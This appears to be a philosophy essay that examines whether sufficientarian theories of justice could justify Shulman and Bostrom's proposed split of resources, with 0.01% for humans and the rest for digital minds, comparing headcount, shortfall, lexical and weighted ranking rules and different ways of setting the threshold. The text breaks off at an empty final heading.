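# Sufficiency thresholds and a small human share of resources beside digital minds

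## The proposed split and the idea of having enough

Sufficientarianism is a family of views in political philosophy that treat everyone having enough as especially important to justice. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its modern form in a 1987 essay, and others have since applied it to poverty relief, schooling, health care and the duties of the living to later generations. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked how humans might share resources with computer-based minds that could get far more good out of them. One arrangement they found attractive would give humanity 0.01% of all resources and the digital minds the other 99.99%. Whether that would wrong anyone depends a good deal on whether justice concerns how much people have compared with others, or only whether they have enough.

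### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter morally for their own sake. No one knows whether any exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and they note that some philosophers would grant moral standing even to an AI that was not. They ask what follows if many such minds exist and are better than humans at turning resources into welfare. They call such a mind a super-beneficiary, "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick used it in 1974 to argue against utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom avoid the name because they consider it pejorative, and they treat the creature as something engineers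 might build.

They describe nine routes to it. The simplest is the cost of living. A human needs food, housing, transport and a body that disease and pollution can damage, whereas a digital mind needs hardware and electricity, and hardware has been getting cheaper for decades. In their example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which adds up to 120 months of life instead of one. Anyone who gives the two kinds of mind equal standing would then find it hard to favour the human when energy is scarce. Another route is speed. Processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Until the technology reaches its limits, doubling the hardware would roughly double the experienced life, so a single digital mind could keep turning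 wealth into welfare long after a human had run out of useful things to buy.

The third route is copying. Software reproduces as fast as someone can supply machines to run it, so the population of digital minds could multiply within a fraction of a human lifetime. A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses a population's total welfare with how well each member uses resources. A huge digital population would produce more total welfare than a small human one, but its members would not be super-beneficiaries if each used resources no better than a person does. The objection is right about the definition. The critique also fairly complains that the paper offers little evidence that digital minds could subsist cheaply, beyond the expectation that hardware prices will keep falling. Copying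 still matters to the division of resources, because anyone who counts the creation of happy new lives as a good can always use more hardware to run another mind.

Some of the remaining routes depend on a particular theory of welfare. Minds with more intense pleasures would be super-beneficiaries if welfare is pleasure. If welfare is getting what one wants, so would minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist, one of the paper's examples. Shulman and Bostrom think the variety of routes makes their conclusion robust, because only one has to work.

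### Three policies and two estimates

For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, the upshot is grim. Shulman and Bostrom state it without softening: once super-beneficiaries exist, and if everyone complies, humans ought to hand over all their resources and perish when they are no longer useful. Most people would refuse, and most moral theories would let them. But the opposite policy, under which humans keep everything, would deny resources to beings that could live very well on them. So the two authors set three policies side by side:

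- **A**: humans get all the resources
- **B**: super-beneficiaries get all of them
- **C**: super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans keep the remaining 0.01%

They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian. If the welfare of super-beneficiaries rises in proportion to their resources, withholding one part in ten thousand of those resources reduces total welfare by the same fraction, and whatever welfare humans get from their share makes up a little of the loss.

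Their other estimate, that C may be 90% or more as desirable as A "from an ordinary human perspective", is much less secure. Shulman and Bostrom support it with a single premise, that digital minds would make possible astronomical wealth, many orders of magnitude above today's total. The estimate depends on that growth being very large. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 0.01% of it would leave humanity with a hundredth of what it has now. Growth by a factor of ten thousand would make the human share equal to today's whole economy, and growth by a factor of a million would make it a hundred times that.

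Besides wealth, the 90% figure requires that extra resources do very little for people who are already rich, because every human would have ten thousand times as much under A as under C, however rich both worlds were. The Forum critique notes that the paper never spells out this step but presumably assumes diminishing marginal utility (each further unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before). The result depends heavily on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of a person's resources, a common assumption in economics, starting from zero at some baseline. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of welfare, and C always has four fewer of these increases than A. If A would give each person a trillion times the baseline, or twelve tenfold increases, C would be worth eight twelfths as much, or about 67%. To reach 90%, A would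 have to give each person forty tenfold increases. Suppose instead that welfare approaches a ceiling, and that the distance to the ceiling halves whenever resources double. With the same trillion, C would then be practically as good as A.

So the second estimate is as much a claim about a ceiling on human welfare as about growth. In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom expressed some doubt about such a ceiling because an advanced civilisation might invent expensive new ways for humans to live extremely well. According to the critique, this doesn't outright contradict the later paper's estimate, since both claims are only about what may happen.

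### A compromise and its limits

Shulman and Bostrom recommend C as a deal that people can make before anyone knows how things will turn out. They think it is worth giving up some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C, for four reasons. The first is moral error, since a person who backs B could be wrong about whether digital minds feel anything, and a person who backs A could be wrong to discount them. The second is moral pluralism, because C gives people with rival moralities most of what they want. The third is game theory, because parties that fight for everything may end up with nothing. The fourth is realpolitik, because humans who still control the resources are unlikely to vote for their own extinction.

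These may well be good reasons, but none is a reason to think that humans are owed 0.01% or that digital minds are owed the rest. The terms of a bargain depend on the strength of the parties, and a hedge against error depends on how confident the hedger is. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this, calling the arrangement defensible as a practical compromise "whether or not it is optimal at the level of fundamental moral theory". They compare it to the ordinary willingness to protect minorities that are expensive to support, among which they list the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos and the British Royal Family. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) present the same three policies again, explicitly as tentative ideas that they do not officially endorse. They also give three possible minimum levels for humanity. The most generous, control of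 something like 10% of all accessible resources, is a thousand times the human share in C.

They also see that a bargain that looks good in advance might be wrong to carry out later, when the digital minds exist and can ask why a less efficient species should keep anything at all. A theory of justice that supported C would therefore have to explain to the digital minds why humans may keep resources that others could use better, and to the humans why they have no claim to more. Sufficientarianism seems a natural source for both explanations. It holds that people have a strong claim to enough, which would protect the human share, and a much weaker claim or none to anything beyond that, which would explain why the share can be so small.

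### Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

In his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, Frankfurt argued against the belief that economic equality is valuable in itself. He held that what matters morally is that each person has enough money. If everyone did, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others" (quoted in Timmer 2021, *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*). When he reissued the argument in *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote that such differences would be of "no special or deliberate concern". On its face, this claim is weaker and leaves a little more room for inequality to matter in some way even when everyone has enough.

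For Frankfurt, a person has enough money when he is content with having no more than he has, or when it is reasonable for him to be content with that. This sets the level well above survival, because it is hardly reasonable to be content with barely staying alive. Under the second condition, a billionaire who craves another billion still has enough. The first condition is more awkward, because a man whom long poverty has taught to expect nothing may be content with very little, and read literally, the definition says he has enough. Later writers have mostly replaced money and contentment with welfare, resources more broadly, or capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. Whatever the measure, the threshold is the level at which a being counts as having enough.

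Two ideas compete with Frankfurt's, and Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, was the first to separate them clearly. One is that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The other is that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Parfit imagines a world divided into two halves, where the people in each half don't know the other exists. In one version, half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The units measure benefit, so a step from 100 to 101 is worth as much to a person as a step from 200 to 201.

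An egalitarian has a reason to prefer the second version because it removes the gap, even though it lowers the average from 150 to 140. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, compares the 40 units that the worse-off half gains with the 60 that the better-off half loses. They prefer the second version if a unit for the worse off counts, on average, more than one and a half times as much as a unit for the better off. For a follower of Frankfurt, the choice depends on the threshold. If it is 90, everyone has enough in both versions, and sufficiency gives no reason to choose between them. If it is 120, half the people in the first version have too little and everyone in the second has enough, so sufficiency favours the second. It would favour the second just as much if the better-off half had 1,000 in the first version, because the size of the gap is irrelevant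 to sufficiency.

The same world also shows how equality and priority differ. Suppose someone reduced the half at 200 to 100 and gave nothing to the others. A person who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that this improves things in one respect. A prioritarian or a follower of Frankfurt would see no improvement in any respect.

The percentages in C don't settle whether it is an extreme case of Parfit's unequal world, with humanity as the poor half, because they give shares of the total rather than shares per head. If digital minds outnumbered humans by more than 9,999 to one, which is quite conceivable given how fast they can be copied, each human would hold more resources under C than the average digital mind. An egalitarian about resources would then object that humans get too much. For a sufficientarian, it doesn't matter which group has more per head. Much of the view's appeal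 here is that it directs attention to what a human life would be like if humanity held 0.01% of resources.

The core of Frankfurt's doctrine, now called the positive thesis, is that it matters in itself that people reach the threshold. An egalitarian might want everyone to reach some level because this narrows a gap, and a prioritarian because those below it are badly off, but neither would attach importance to the line as such. Timmer writes that a sufficientarian has non-instrumental reasons to put benefits below the threshold ahead of benefits above it. This priority may be absolute, so that no gain above the line could outweigh a lack below it, or it may only give extra weight to benefits below the line. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* states the positive thesis in terms of "particularly weighty reasons" to secure enough for people, which is compatible with both. Frankfurt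 added a negative thesis, that no further distributive principle applies once everyone has enough. Some of his successors have replaced it with a shift thesis, on which the reasons for benefiting people change at the threshold but do not disappear.

### What the principle leaves open

By itself, the positive thesis supports giving humans some absolute level of welfare or resources, but it does not imply a share of 0.01% or any other percentage. Anyone using it to judge C would first have to settle several other questions.

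The most obvious question is where the threshold lies. If the standard is Frankfurt's contentment, and growth is as large as Shulman and Bostrom expect, humans would have far more than enough under C, and a much smaller share would also do. If having enough means having access to the best lives that advanced technology could offer, 0.01% might fall short. The threshold may also rise over time, as people's idea of a decent life has risen with average incomes. If that continued in an economy dominated by digital minds, a share that was ample at the start could become inadequate even if nobody took any of it away.

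A sufficientarian must also say how to rank outcomes in which some beings fall below the threshold. Bringing as many as possible up to it can mean abandoning those furthest below, while reducing the total shortfall can mean that fewer reach it. Under C, the surplus left once everyone has reached the threshold might be nearly all the resources. C gives that surplus to the beings that would use it most efficiently, but the positive thesis does not require this.

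The remaining question is who the principle covers. Frankfurt wrote about people and their money. If digital minds also have a claim to enough, the population with that claim can grow as fast as digital minds can be copied, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that an equal basic income for humans and digital minds could quickly exhaust any budget. Some digital minds might then need the resources in the human share to reach the threshold, and the principle that seemed to protect that share could be used to argue for taking it.

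## How sufficiency principles rank distributions

Sufficientarians can easily choose between an option that gives everyone enough and one that doesn't. The choice is harder when every option leaves somebody short, or when bringing the last person up to the threshold would impose large losses on others. Sufficientarians have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules can disagree. Some would let humans perish if enough digital minds gained, while others would forbid this however many gained.

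### What the rules share

Timmer argues that every sufficientarian view combines three claims. The continuum claim is that at least two of the ranges that matter to justice lie on a single scale. For example, having too little money and having plenty are both ranges on a scale of how much money someone has. The priority claim is that there are reasons to put benefits in some ranges ahead of benefits in others, and that these reasons don't derive from another goal, such as equality. The deficiency claim is that lower ranges on the scale have priority over higher ones.

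The priority, continuum and deficiency claims each rule out some views. John Rawls gave basic liberties strict priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity strict priority over the distribution of resources. He accepted the priority claim but not the continuum claim, because liberties and resources lie on separate scales. Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept the continuum claim but not the priority claim, because they don't think any threshold on the scale matters in itself. The deficiency claim rules out a strange view that puts people above some threshold first because they lack nothing. Timmer can't see what reasons could support that view.

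The three claims do not specify what "priority" means. Priority could go to any benefit for a person below the threshold, or to benefits that lift someone over it. Timmer thinks a sufficientarian must accept both kinds of priority and then decide which takes precedence when they conflict. The ranking rules differ largely in how they resolve this conflict.

### The formulas

Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the levels of the people in a distribution u, and let θ be the threshold. The levels may measure welfare, resources or anything else a person can have enough of. For now, θ can be any number.

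Under the headcount rule, the best distribution is the one with the most people at or above the threshold:

H(u) = the number of people with uᵢ ≥ θ

Frankfurt favoured this rule for cases where there is too little to go round. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, treat it as the core sufficientarian criterion. An alternative is to add up how far people fall short and choose the distribution with the smallest sum:

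D(u) = Σ max(0, θ − uᵢ)

Anyone at or above θ adds nothing to this total. Someone eight units short adds as much as eight people who are one unit short each, and many sufficientarians think that undercounts the worst cases. On the philosopher Roger Crisp's view, a benefit to someone below the threshold matters more the worse off that person is. Robert Huseby, another defender of sufficiency, uses two thresholds and gives especially strong priority to people below the lower one. A simple way to put extra weight on deep shortfalls is to square them before adding:

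D₂(u) = Σ max(0, θ − uᵢ)²

None of these formulas registers anything that happens above θ. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, add a step for that purpose. They calculate two sums, one for the people below the threshold and one for everybody else:

L(u) = Σ [g(uᵢ) − δL], over people with uᵢ < θ

M(u) = Σ [g(uᵢ) − δH], over people with uᵢ ≥ θ

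A distribution u is better than v if L(u) > L(v), or if L(u) = L(v) and M(u) > M(v). The function g rises with a person's level, but more and more slowly below the threshold, so a unit is worth most to the people furthest down. Setting g(uᵢ) = −(θ − uᵢ)² below the threshold and δL = 0 gives the squared shortfalls again, with a minus sign. A larger δL adds a fixed penalty for each person below θ, however close that person is, and as the penalty grows without limit the ranking approaches the headcount rule. δH matters mainly when the options contain different numbers of people.

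This expresses lexical priority mathematically. The sum M only breaks ties in L, so no gain above the threshold, however large, can make up for even the smallest loss in L.

An example with four people and a threshold of 10 shows how the rules diverge.

| Rule | P = (10, 10, 9, 2) | Q = (12, 9, 9, 8) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at or above 10 | 2 | 1 | P |
| Total shortfall | 9 | 4 | Q |
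| Sum of squared shortfalls | 65 | 6 | Q |

With squared shortfalls in L, the lexical rule also ranks Q first, without using its tie-breaker. Replacing the 12 in Q with a 10 would therefore not change the ranking.

The two shortfall rules can also disagree with each other. In R = (9, 7, 7, 7), nobody reaches the threshold and the total shortfall is 10, which is slightly worse than in P. But nobody in R is far below the threshold, so the squared shortfalls add up to only 28, which makes R much better than P by that measure.

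### Counting heads or closing gaps

Critics of the headcount rule say that it gets the order of priority backwards. Suppose one person has 9 units and another has 1, the threshold is still 10, and we can give either one unit to the first person or eight units to the second. The headcount rule favours giving the single unit, because (10, 1) has one person with enough and (9, 9) has none. The worse-off person misses out on a benefit eight times as large as the one given to the better-off person, who was already close to the threshold.

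Alcantud and colleagues give a worse example, in which the person with less loses everything so that the other can reach the threshold. On their scale from 0 to 1, with the threshold at one half, the headcount rule ranks the pair (5/8, 0) above the pair (3/8, 1/4) when everyone else's level stays the same. Under this rule, it is an improvement to take a quarter from someone who has only that and give it to someone with three eighths. This violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard requirement in welfare economics that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions.

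Sufficientarians usually reply by amending the principle. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, notes that most of them now aim to provide enough "or as close to enough as is possible", and that the objection has no force against this version. Someone who cares about deprivation has no reason to lose interest in a person because that person can't be brought up to the threshold. Both shortfall rules fit the amended principle, and both rank (9, 9) above (10, 1).

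The headcount rule does better in Frankfurt's lifeboat cases. Suppose there are ten units of food for two people, and each needs all ten to live. One person survives under (10, 0), and both die under (5, 5). The headcount rule favours (10, 0). The total shortfall is 10 either way, so the total shortfall rule is indifferent. The squared shortfalls sum to 100 under (10, 0) and 50 under (5, 5), so the squared rule favours (5, 5). Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, argue that Crisp's and Huseby's views also favour (5, 5), because both philosophers favour the worse off among people below the threshold. They treat this as a defect, though Cato says in a footnote that he does not think saving one is the right answer.

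Cato and Chung also construct a compromise, which adds to the weighted shortfall a fixed moral penalty for each person who remains below the threshold. With simple shortfalls and a penalty of c per person, P has a total of 9 + 2c and Q has 4 + 3c, so P is better once c exceeds 5. With squared shortfalls, c would have to exceed 59. Cato and Chung prove that a large enough penalty always gives the lifeboat answer, but they concede that this comes close to begging the question. The only guide to the size of the penalty is that it must be large enough to give the answer its author already wanted.

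### Policies A, B and C

Now suppose the distribution contains only the humans who are alive when the choice is made, and 0.01% of resources is enough to bring each of them to the threshold. Under A, where humans keep everything, they are all far above the threshold. Under C, they are all at or above it. Under B, they have nothing and die.

The headcount of people who have enough is the whole human population under A and C, and zero under B. The total shortfall is zero under A and C and very large under B, and squaring the shortfalls doesn't change this. The lexical rule gives the same result at its first step. So every rule ranks B below A and C, and none ranks A against C without a tie-breaker.

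If the levels measured well-being over a whole life, as they do for Bossert and colleagues, the headcount under B would be somewhat above zero. Someone who had already lived long and well might reach the threshold even if B cut their remaining years short. Younger people would still fall below it, so B would still rank lower.

This gives a defender of C only half of what they need, because it gives no reason to think that humans would do wrong by keeping everything. The tie-breaker of Bossert and colleagues, applied to humans alone, would favour A, since each human has more under A than under C. If only humans count, A is also better under the strong Pareto principle, on which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The tie-breaker could rank C above A only if it included the welfare of digital minds, and whether it should is a separate question.

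The tie between A and C would also break if C left one human slightly below the threshold and A left none. Every rule would then favour A, including the lexical rule, whatever its tie-breaker. This could happen even if the average under C were generous, because C gives a share to humanity as a whole and people might divide it very unequally.

### Lexical or weighted priority

Knight grants that some threshold matters in itself and objects only to the lexical priority that most sufficientarians give it. In his magnitude case, the threshold is 100, and the options are to have one person at 200 and another at 99, or both at 100. Lexical priority selects the second option, so one person gives up 100 units for the other to gain one. The equality of the second option can't help justify this, because lexical sufficientarians give equality no weight while anyone is below the threshold.

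His number case increases the number of people who lose. In the first option, ten people are at 200 and one is at 99. In the second, all eleven are at 100. Lexical priority again selects the second option, although ten people lose 100 units each and one person gains a single unit. Adding billions more people at 200 to the first option, all of whom would be at 100 in the second, would not change the ranking.

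Crisp can reply to the magnitude case that he gives absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits, and one unit out of a hundred might well be trivial. But this moves the problem to the line between trivial and nontrivial benefits. Knight answers that a benefit just short of that line would have almost no weight, while a slightly larger one would outweigh any gain above the threshold.

Lasse Nielsen, another defender of sufficiency, gives a more radical answer. He sets the threshold at the point where a value is sated, so that nobody can have more of what matters to justice than a person at the threshold. The person at 200 is then no better off in the relevant respect than the person at 100, and nobody loses anything in Knight's cases. Knight sets this version aside, arguing that priority for benefits below a threshold means nothing if there can be no benefits above it. That seems too quick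 here. If humans really do have a point of satiation and C would take them there, they would have no complaint of this kind about the resources they gave up, and we should expect A and C to tie.

Crisp and Huseby also object to the kind of adding up that the number case relies on. If small gains to many people can outweigh a serious loss to one, then enough minor disappointments could outweigh one person's lasting agony. The standard example, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is a man receiving electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Most people think the broadcaster should interrupt the match to rescue him, however many viewers there are.

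Knight replies that ordinary practice often goes the other way. He imagines an airport replacing its shabbiest terminal. Ten million passengers a year get shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings, and although the building work will probably cause a handful of serious injuries, most of us would still think it right to go ahead. He suspects that the transmitter case distorts people's judgement because it sets one identifiable victim against an anonymous crowd. The point has some force, but the airport imposes only a small risk on each worker, while B would impose certain death on every human, which makes B closer to the transmitter case.

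Knight proposes that sufficientarians replace lexical priority with a weighted version of their view. His example counts each unit above the threshold once and each unit below it 101 times. For (200, 99) this gives 100 + 199 × 101 = 20,199, and for (100, 100) it gives 200 × 101 = 20,200. The weighted version still makes the sacrifice in the magnitude case, by a margin of one, but would stop doing so at any weight under 100. In the number case the weight would have to exceed 1,000 to justify the loss, so at 101 the ten people keep what they have. Knight argues that the plausibility of a weighted view depends on its weights, which its defenders have to justify. On his model, a full theory also needs a formula for priority to the worse off and a figure for how much the threshold counts relative to that priority.

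For humans alone, the weighted version ranks A above C, because gains above the threshold keep some value, and it still ranks B last. Once the sum includes the welfare of digital minds, the choice between B and C has the structure of Knight's number case on an enormous scale. Suppose that eight billion humans would each be at 100 under C and at 0 under B, and that each digital mind would be at 200 under B and, with 0.01% less, at 199.98 under C. At a weight of 101, keeping the humans at the threshold is worth about 81 trillion units, while each digital mind loses 0.02. If there are more than about half a million digital minds per human, their combined loss is greater and B ranks best.

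A higher weight would only raise that number in proportion. Given how quickly digital minds could multiply, a weighted sufficientarian who adds up gains can't promise humans that B will be ruled out. Crisp suggested, for a different theory, that the number of beneficiaries should matter less the better off they are, and applying that idea here could soften the result. Lexical priority does protect humans against any number of digital minds that already have enough, but whoever relies on it must also accept the verdict on (200, 99). Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, defends what he calls semi-strong sufficientarianism, which gives freedom from deprivation lexical priority in some cases and weighted priority in others. Applied to the split, a natural version would make protection absolute against losing one's life and weighted for small shortfalls just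 below the threshold.

### Jumps at the threshold

Roughly, a ranking is continuous if tiny changes in a distribution can't reverse it. More exactly, whenever distribution A is better than distribution B, A is also better than every distribution close enough to B, and every distribution close enough to A is also better than B.

The headcount rule fails this continuity test. With the threshold at 10, it ranks (10, 10) above (12, 5), because two people reach the threshold rather than one. If both people in the first pair fall to 9.99, or to any other level below 10, the ranking reverses, because neither reaches it. Cato and Chung prove that the compromise rule for lifeboats is also discontinuous whenever it adds a penalty for being below the threshold. A plain shortfall rule is continuous, because a person's shortfall shrinks smoothly to zero as they approach the threshold. Adding a lexical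 tie-breaker makes it discontinuous. If ties go to the larger total above the threshold, (20, 10) beats (15, 10), but (20, 9.99) loses to (15, 10). Bossert and colleagues accept this and require continuity only on each side of the threshold separately.

Cato and Chung think continuity matters because nobody can measure well-being precisely. A ranking that can flip on a difference smaller than the measurement error can't guide choices reliably. This would be a practical problem for the split. Suppose a lexical sufficientarian ranks C above A because the tie-breaker includes the welfare of digital minds. An estimate that mistakenly put one human a hundredth of a unit below the threshold under C would reverse the ranking.

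Ben Davies defends sufficientarianism against this criticism by arguing that two distributions with almost the same welfare may differ greatly in something else that matters, such as autonomy. Cato and Chung answer that this is an objection to welfarism, the view that only welfare matters, and not to continuity. If a theory had a threshold for autonomy, its evaluation of a distribution would jump when autonomy crossed that threshold, even if welfare stayed fixed.

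They also reject the suggestion that satiable values explain the jump. Autonomy might rise steadily with a person's resources up to some point and then stay level, or it might leap by 100 units at that point and then stay level. It is sated in both cases, but it jumps only in the second. Values that a person simply has or lacks would formally avoid the difficulty, because a scale with only two levels has nothing in between. But a theory built on such values couldn't distinguish someone who barely misses the threshold from someone who is starving.

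Chung prefers prospect utilitarianism, which adds up individual utilities as ordinary utilitarianism does but gives each person a utility curve that bends at the threshold. Psychologists found this shape in people's attitudes to gains and losses. Losses below a reference point weigh more than equal gains above it, and the curve flattens in both directions. Chung argues that the theory favors getting as many people as possible to the threshold and saving the one survivor in the lifeboat, without any jumps in value. This makes it attractive if continuity is the main worry. But because it adds up utilities, enough small gains to others can still outweigh one person's sufficiency. It would have the same trouble with B as Knight's weighted version once digital minds counted.

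### What the axioms in economics establish

Economists came late to sufficiency, but in the last few years several have tried to find which basic principles, or axioms, a person must accept to arrive at a given rule. They usually prove that a ranking satisfies a short list of axioms if and only if it is that rule.

Alcantud and colleagues show that the headcount rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Raising people's levels must never make a distribution worse. People whose level is the same in both options must not affect the comparison. If one distribution is better than another, raising one of its members to the highest possible level must not make it the worse of the two, whatever happens to that person in the other. And there must be some level such that everyone having it is better than one person being below it while all the others are equal, however high those others are.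 The fourth axiom favours equality, while the third can have very unequal consequences, and they regard this tension as central to the view. They don't defend the headcount rule as a complete theory, and they say that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable should take the theorem as a reason to reject the rule.

Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the set of sufficient levels without assuming a threshold. They require that the ranking be consistent, that it treat people equally, and that people unaffected by a change have no bearing on how it is ranked. Beyond these conditions, they need only an axiom they call sufficientarian judgment. If everyone has the same bundle of goods and a change to Alice's bundle makes society worse off, then under this axiom no change to Bob's bundle can make up any of the loss.

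This allows only two grades of bundle. Suppose there were three: good, middling and bad. If everyone starts at middling and Alice moves to bad, things get worse. Moving Bob from middling to good must then bring no improvement. But a good bundle is better than a middling one, and how much better it makes things can't depend on what has happened to Alice, so Bob's move must bring an improvement. This is a contradiction, so the only possible grades are enough and not enough, and the ranking must depend on how many people have enough.

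Policies A and C both put every human in the higher grade, so anyone who wants to rank one above the other for human-centred reasons must give up at least one of these axioms. Sufficientarian judgment is the obvious one to drop. It goes beyond priority for the worst off, because under it an improvement for anyone better off cannot count at all while somebody is behind.

Bossert and colleagues combine absolute priority for people below the threshold with strong Pareto, which the headcount rule violates because it ignores improvements that don't lift anyone over the threshold. Their theorems mostly concern populations that change in size. In *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) take a practical approach, using a finite list of capability levels that an official could observe. They characterise the yes-or-no judgement that a person has enough, the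 headcount ranking that follows from it, and two rankings based on minimising shortfalls. One minimises the average gap. The other compares the largest gaps first, then the next largest, and so on. In the earlier example both put Q ahead of P, but they order P and R differently, because R's average gap is slightly larger than P's while its largest gap is 3, compared with 8 for P.

Basili and colleagues note that many writers, including some defenders of sufficiency, reject the headcount ranking as a guide to redistribution. They suggest keeping the yes-or-no test to decide whether a society has met the standard and, if it hasn't, using other principles to choose the remedy. On this approach, A and C both pass the test under this section's assumption.

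## Where the threshold for human flourishing could be set

Whether 0.01% of resources would give every human enough depends on what having enough involves, and sufficientarians disagree about that. Some think it means being content, while others think it means being able to do certain things. Either way, they have to name a level and explain why it matters that people reach it. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (Timmer 2021) treats the level and the value of a threshold as separate elements, and the value is harder to supply. Knight gives the example of a patient who needs 100 pills to be free of severe pain and for whom any more would be merely decorative. Knight points out that utilitarians and egalitarians would also want the patient to get 100. They would want this because they care about pain or equality, whereas a sufficientarian needs a level that matters in itself.

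The split is attractive because humans would live very well on a tiny share of resources. A defender of it therefore needs a threshold high enough to count as living very well. Humans' claim to reach that threshold must also be strong enough that others who could use the resources better may not take them. Most accounts meet one of these requirements better than the other.

### Contentment

Robert Huseby applied Frankfurt's test of contentment to welfare instead of money. His upper threshold "equals a level of welfare with which a person is content" (quoted in Timmer, *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*). More recently, he has placed it where people can live a good life. The idea behind this kind of threshold is that contented people have nothing to complain about. Nielsen (2017), in *Tilstrækkelighed og retfærdig fordeling* ("Sufficiency and Distributive Justice"), imagines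 a society in which everyone has everything they want, but some people control far more resources than others. It seems reasonable to him that those with less would have no claim to a transfer.

Humans under the split might meet this standard with very few resources, because people who expect little can be content with little. *Why Equality Matters*, a review of Frankfurt's book in the New Rambler Review, says that people influenced by advertising or great wealth can also refuse to be content with what is plainly enough. It adds that Frankfurt accepts that preferences adapt but doubts that this is a serious problem for his theory. On his view, if someone wants less than she reasonably could, less is enough for her.

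That answer is worrying when applied to the split. If humans learned to expect little, they would have enough with far less than 0.01%, so digital minds that wanted the rest would have a reason to lower human expectations. But people who could see how the digital minds lived might not be content with 10%. Huseby himself thinks contentment is harder to achieve when many others are much better off.

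Frankfurt's other condition, reasonable contentment, only postpones this problem. Whether humans should be content with a ten-thousandth of the world's resources depends partly on whether they have a good claim to more, and the threshold was meant to determine whether they do.

Nielsen has a different objection. He can't see how a lack of full contentment could justify the absolute priority that sufficientarians usually demand. Egalitarians about welfare have an easier task, because they need only say that a discontented person is worse off in one respect than a contented one.

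Nicole Hassoun sets the threshold at a minimally good life, which is more than survival and clearly less than flourishing. Knight classes her account, like Huseby's, as one based on contentment. If growth is anything like what Shulman and Bostrom expect, humans under the split should reach this threshold easily, provided that money is what they need. But this standard doesn't support the claim that others owe humans the much better life that makes the split attractive.

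### Where compassion stops

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Crisp looks for the threshold by asking when priority for the worse off stops making sense. In his Beverly Hills case, ten rich people have a welfare level of 80 and ten thousand super-rich people have 90. You can give fine wine to only one group, which would raise each recipient's welfare by two units. Crisp sees no reason to favour the rich for being worse off, even if the groups were the same size. He thinks only the amount of benefit matters at this level.

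To explain why priority for the worse off has a limit, Crisp borrows Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined observer who takes nobody's side. Utilitarians have often pictured a benevolent spectator, who gives equal benefits equal weight whoever receives them. Crisp's spectator is also compassionate, and cares more about people the worse off they are. The threshold is the level at which this extra concern ends. Compassion in this sense is narrower than everyday compassion. The spectator might well want a very fortunate person with a bad headache to have a painkiller, but Crisp counts that as mere benevolence, because it gives the person's interests no special weight.

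Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, responded to the Beverly Hills case on behalf of equality. In his reply, Crisp (2003) stresses that the spectator's compassion is a theoretical device for tracking just claims, so objections based closely on the ordinary virtue of compassion are unlikely to succeed. This protects the account, but the more the spectator's compassion differs from the feeling we know, the less we can learn from our own feelings about where it would stop.

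Crisp gives one clue about the threshold when he says that compassion extends further than need. He imagines a society where many people are very wealthy and one group is very poor but has everything it could be said to need. He thinks compassion supports at least some transfers to this group, even if its members would spend the money on things they don't need. The example is a little like the split, with humans as the group whose needs are met and digital minds as the far wealthier one. But Crisp denies that relative fairness is a value, so he can't say that the gap itself moves the spectator. The spectator must feel compassion because the poor group's lives fall short in absolute terms. If humans under the split lived like today's billionaires, the spectator would presumably feel no compassion about their finances. Anyone who still felt that humans should get more would probably be responding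 to the inequality.

Using a single welfare threshold for every kind of creature can give implausible priorities. Crisp imagines a contented dog at a welfare level of 3 and a thousand humans in considerable pain at 6. Better biscuits would raise the dog to 4, and pain relief would raise the humans to 20. If the threshold is 5, only the dog is below it, so absolute priority for those below means buying the biscuits. If super-beneficiaries can reach levels far beyond any human life, a threshold suited to them would put every human in the dog's position, permanently below it. The threshold for the human share therefore has to be based on what is enough for a human.

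Nielsen reports two further complaints. The first is that we learn very little about what people have from knowing that they are above the point where compassion stops. The second comes from Temkin, who imagines two people who live well and apply for the same job. The employer turns one down because of her religion. She has a claim of justice, even though nobody has reason to pity her for her life as a whole. Humans under the split could be in her position, with comfortable lives but no access to the institutions that matter.

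### Dignity, duress and domination

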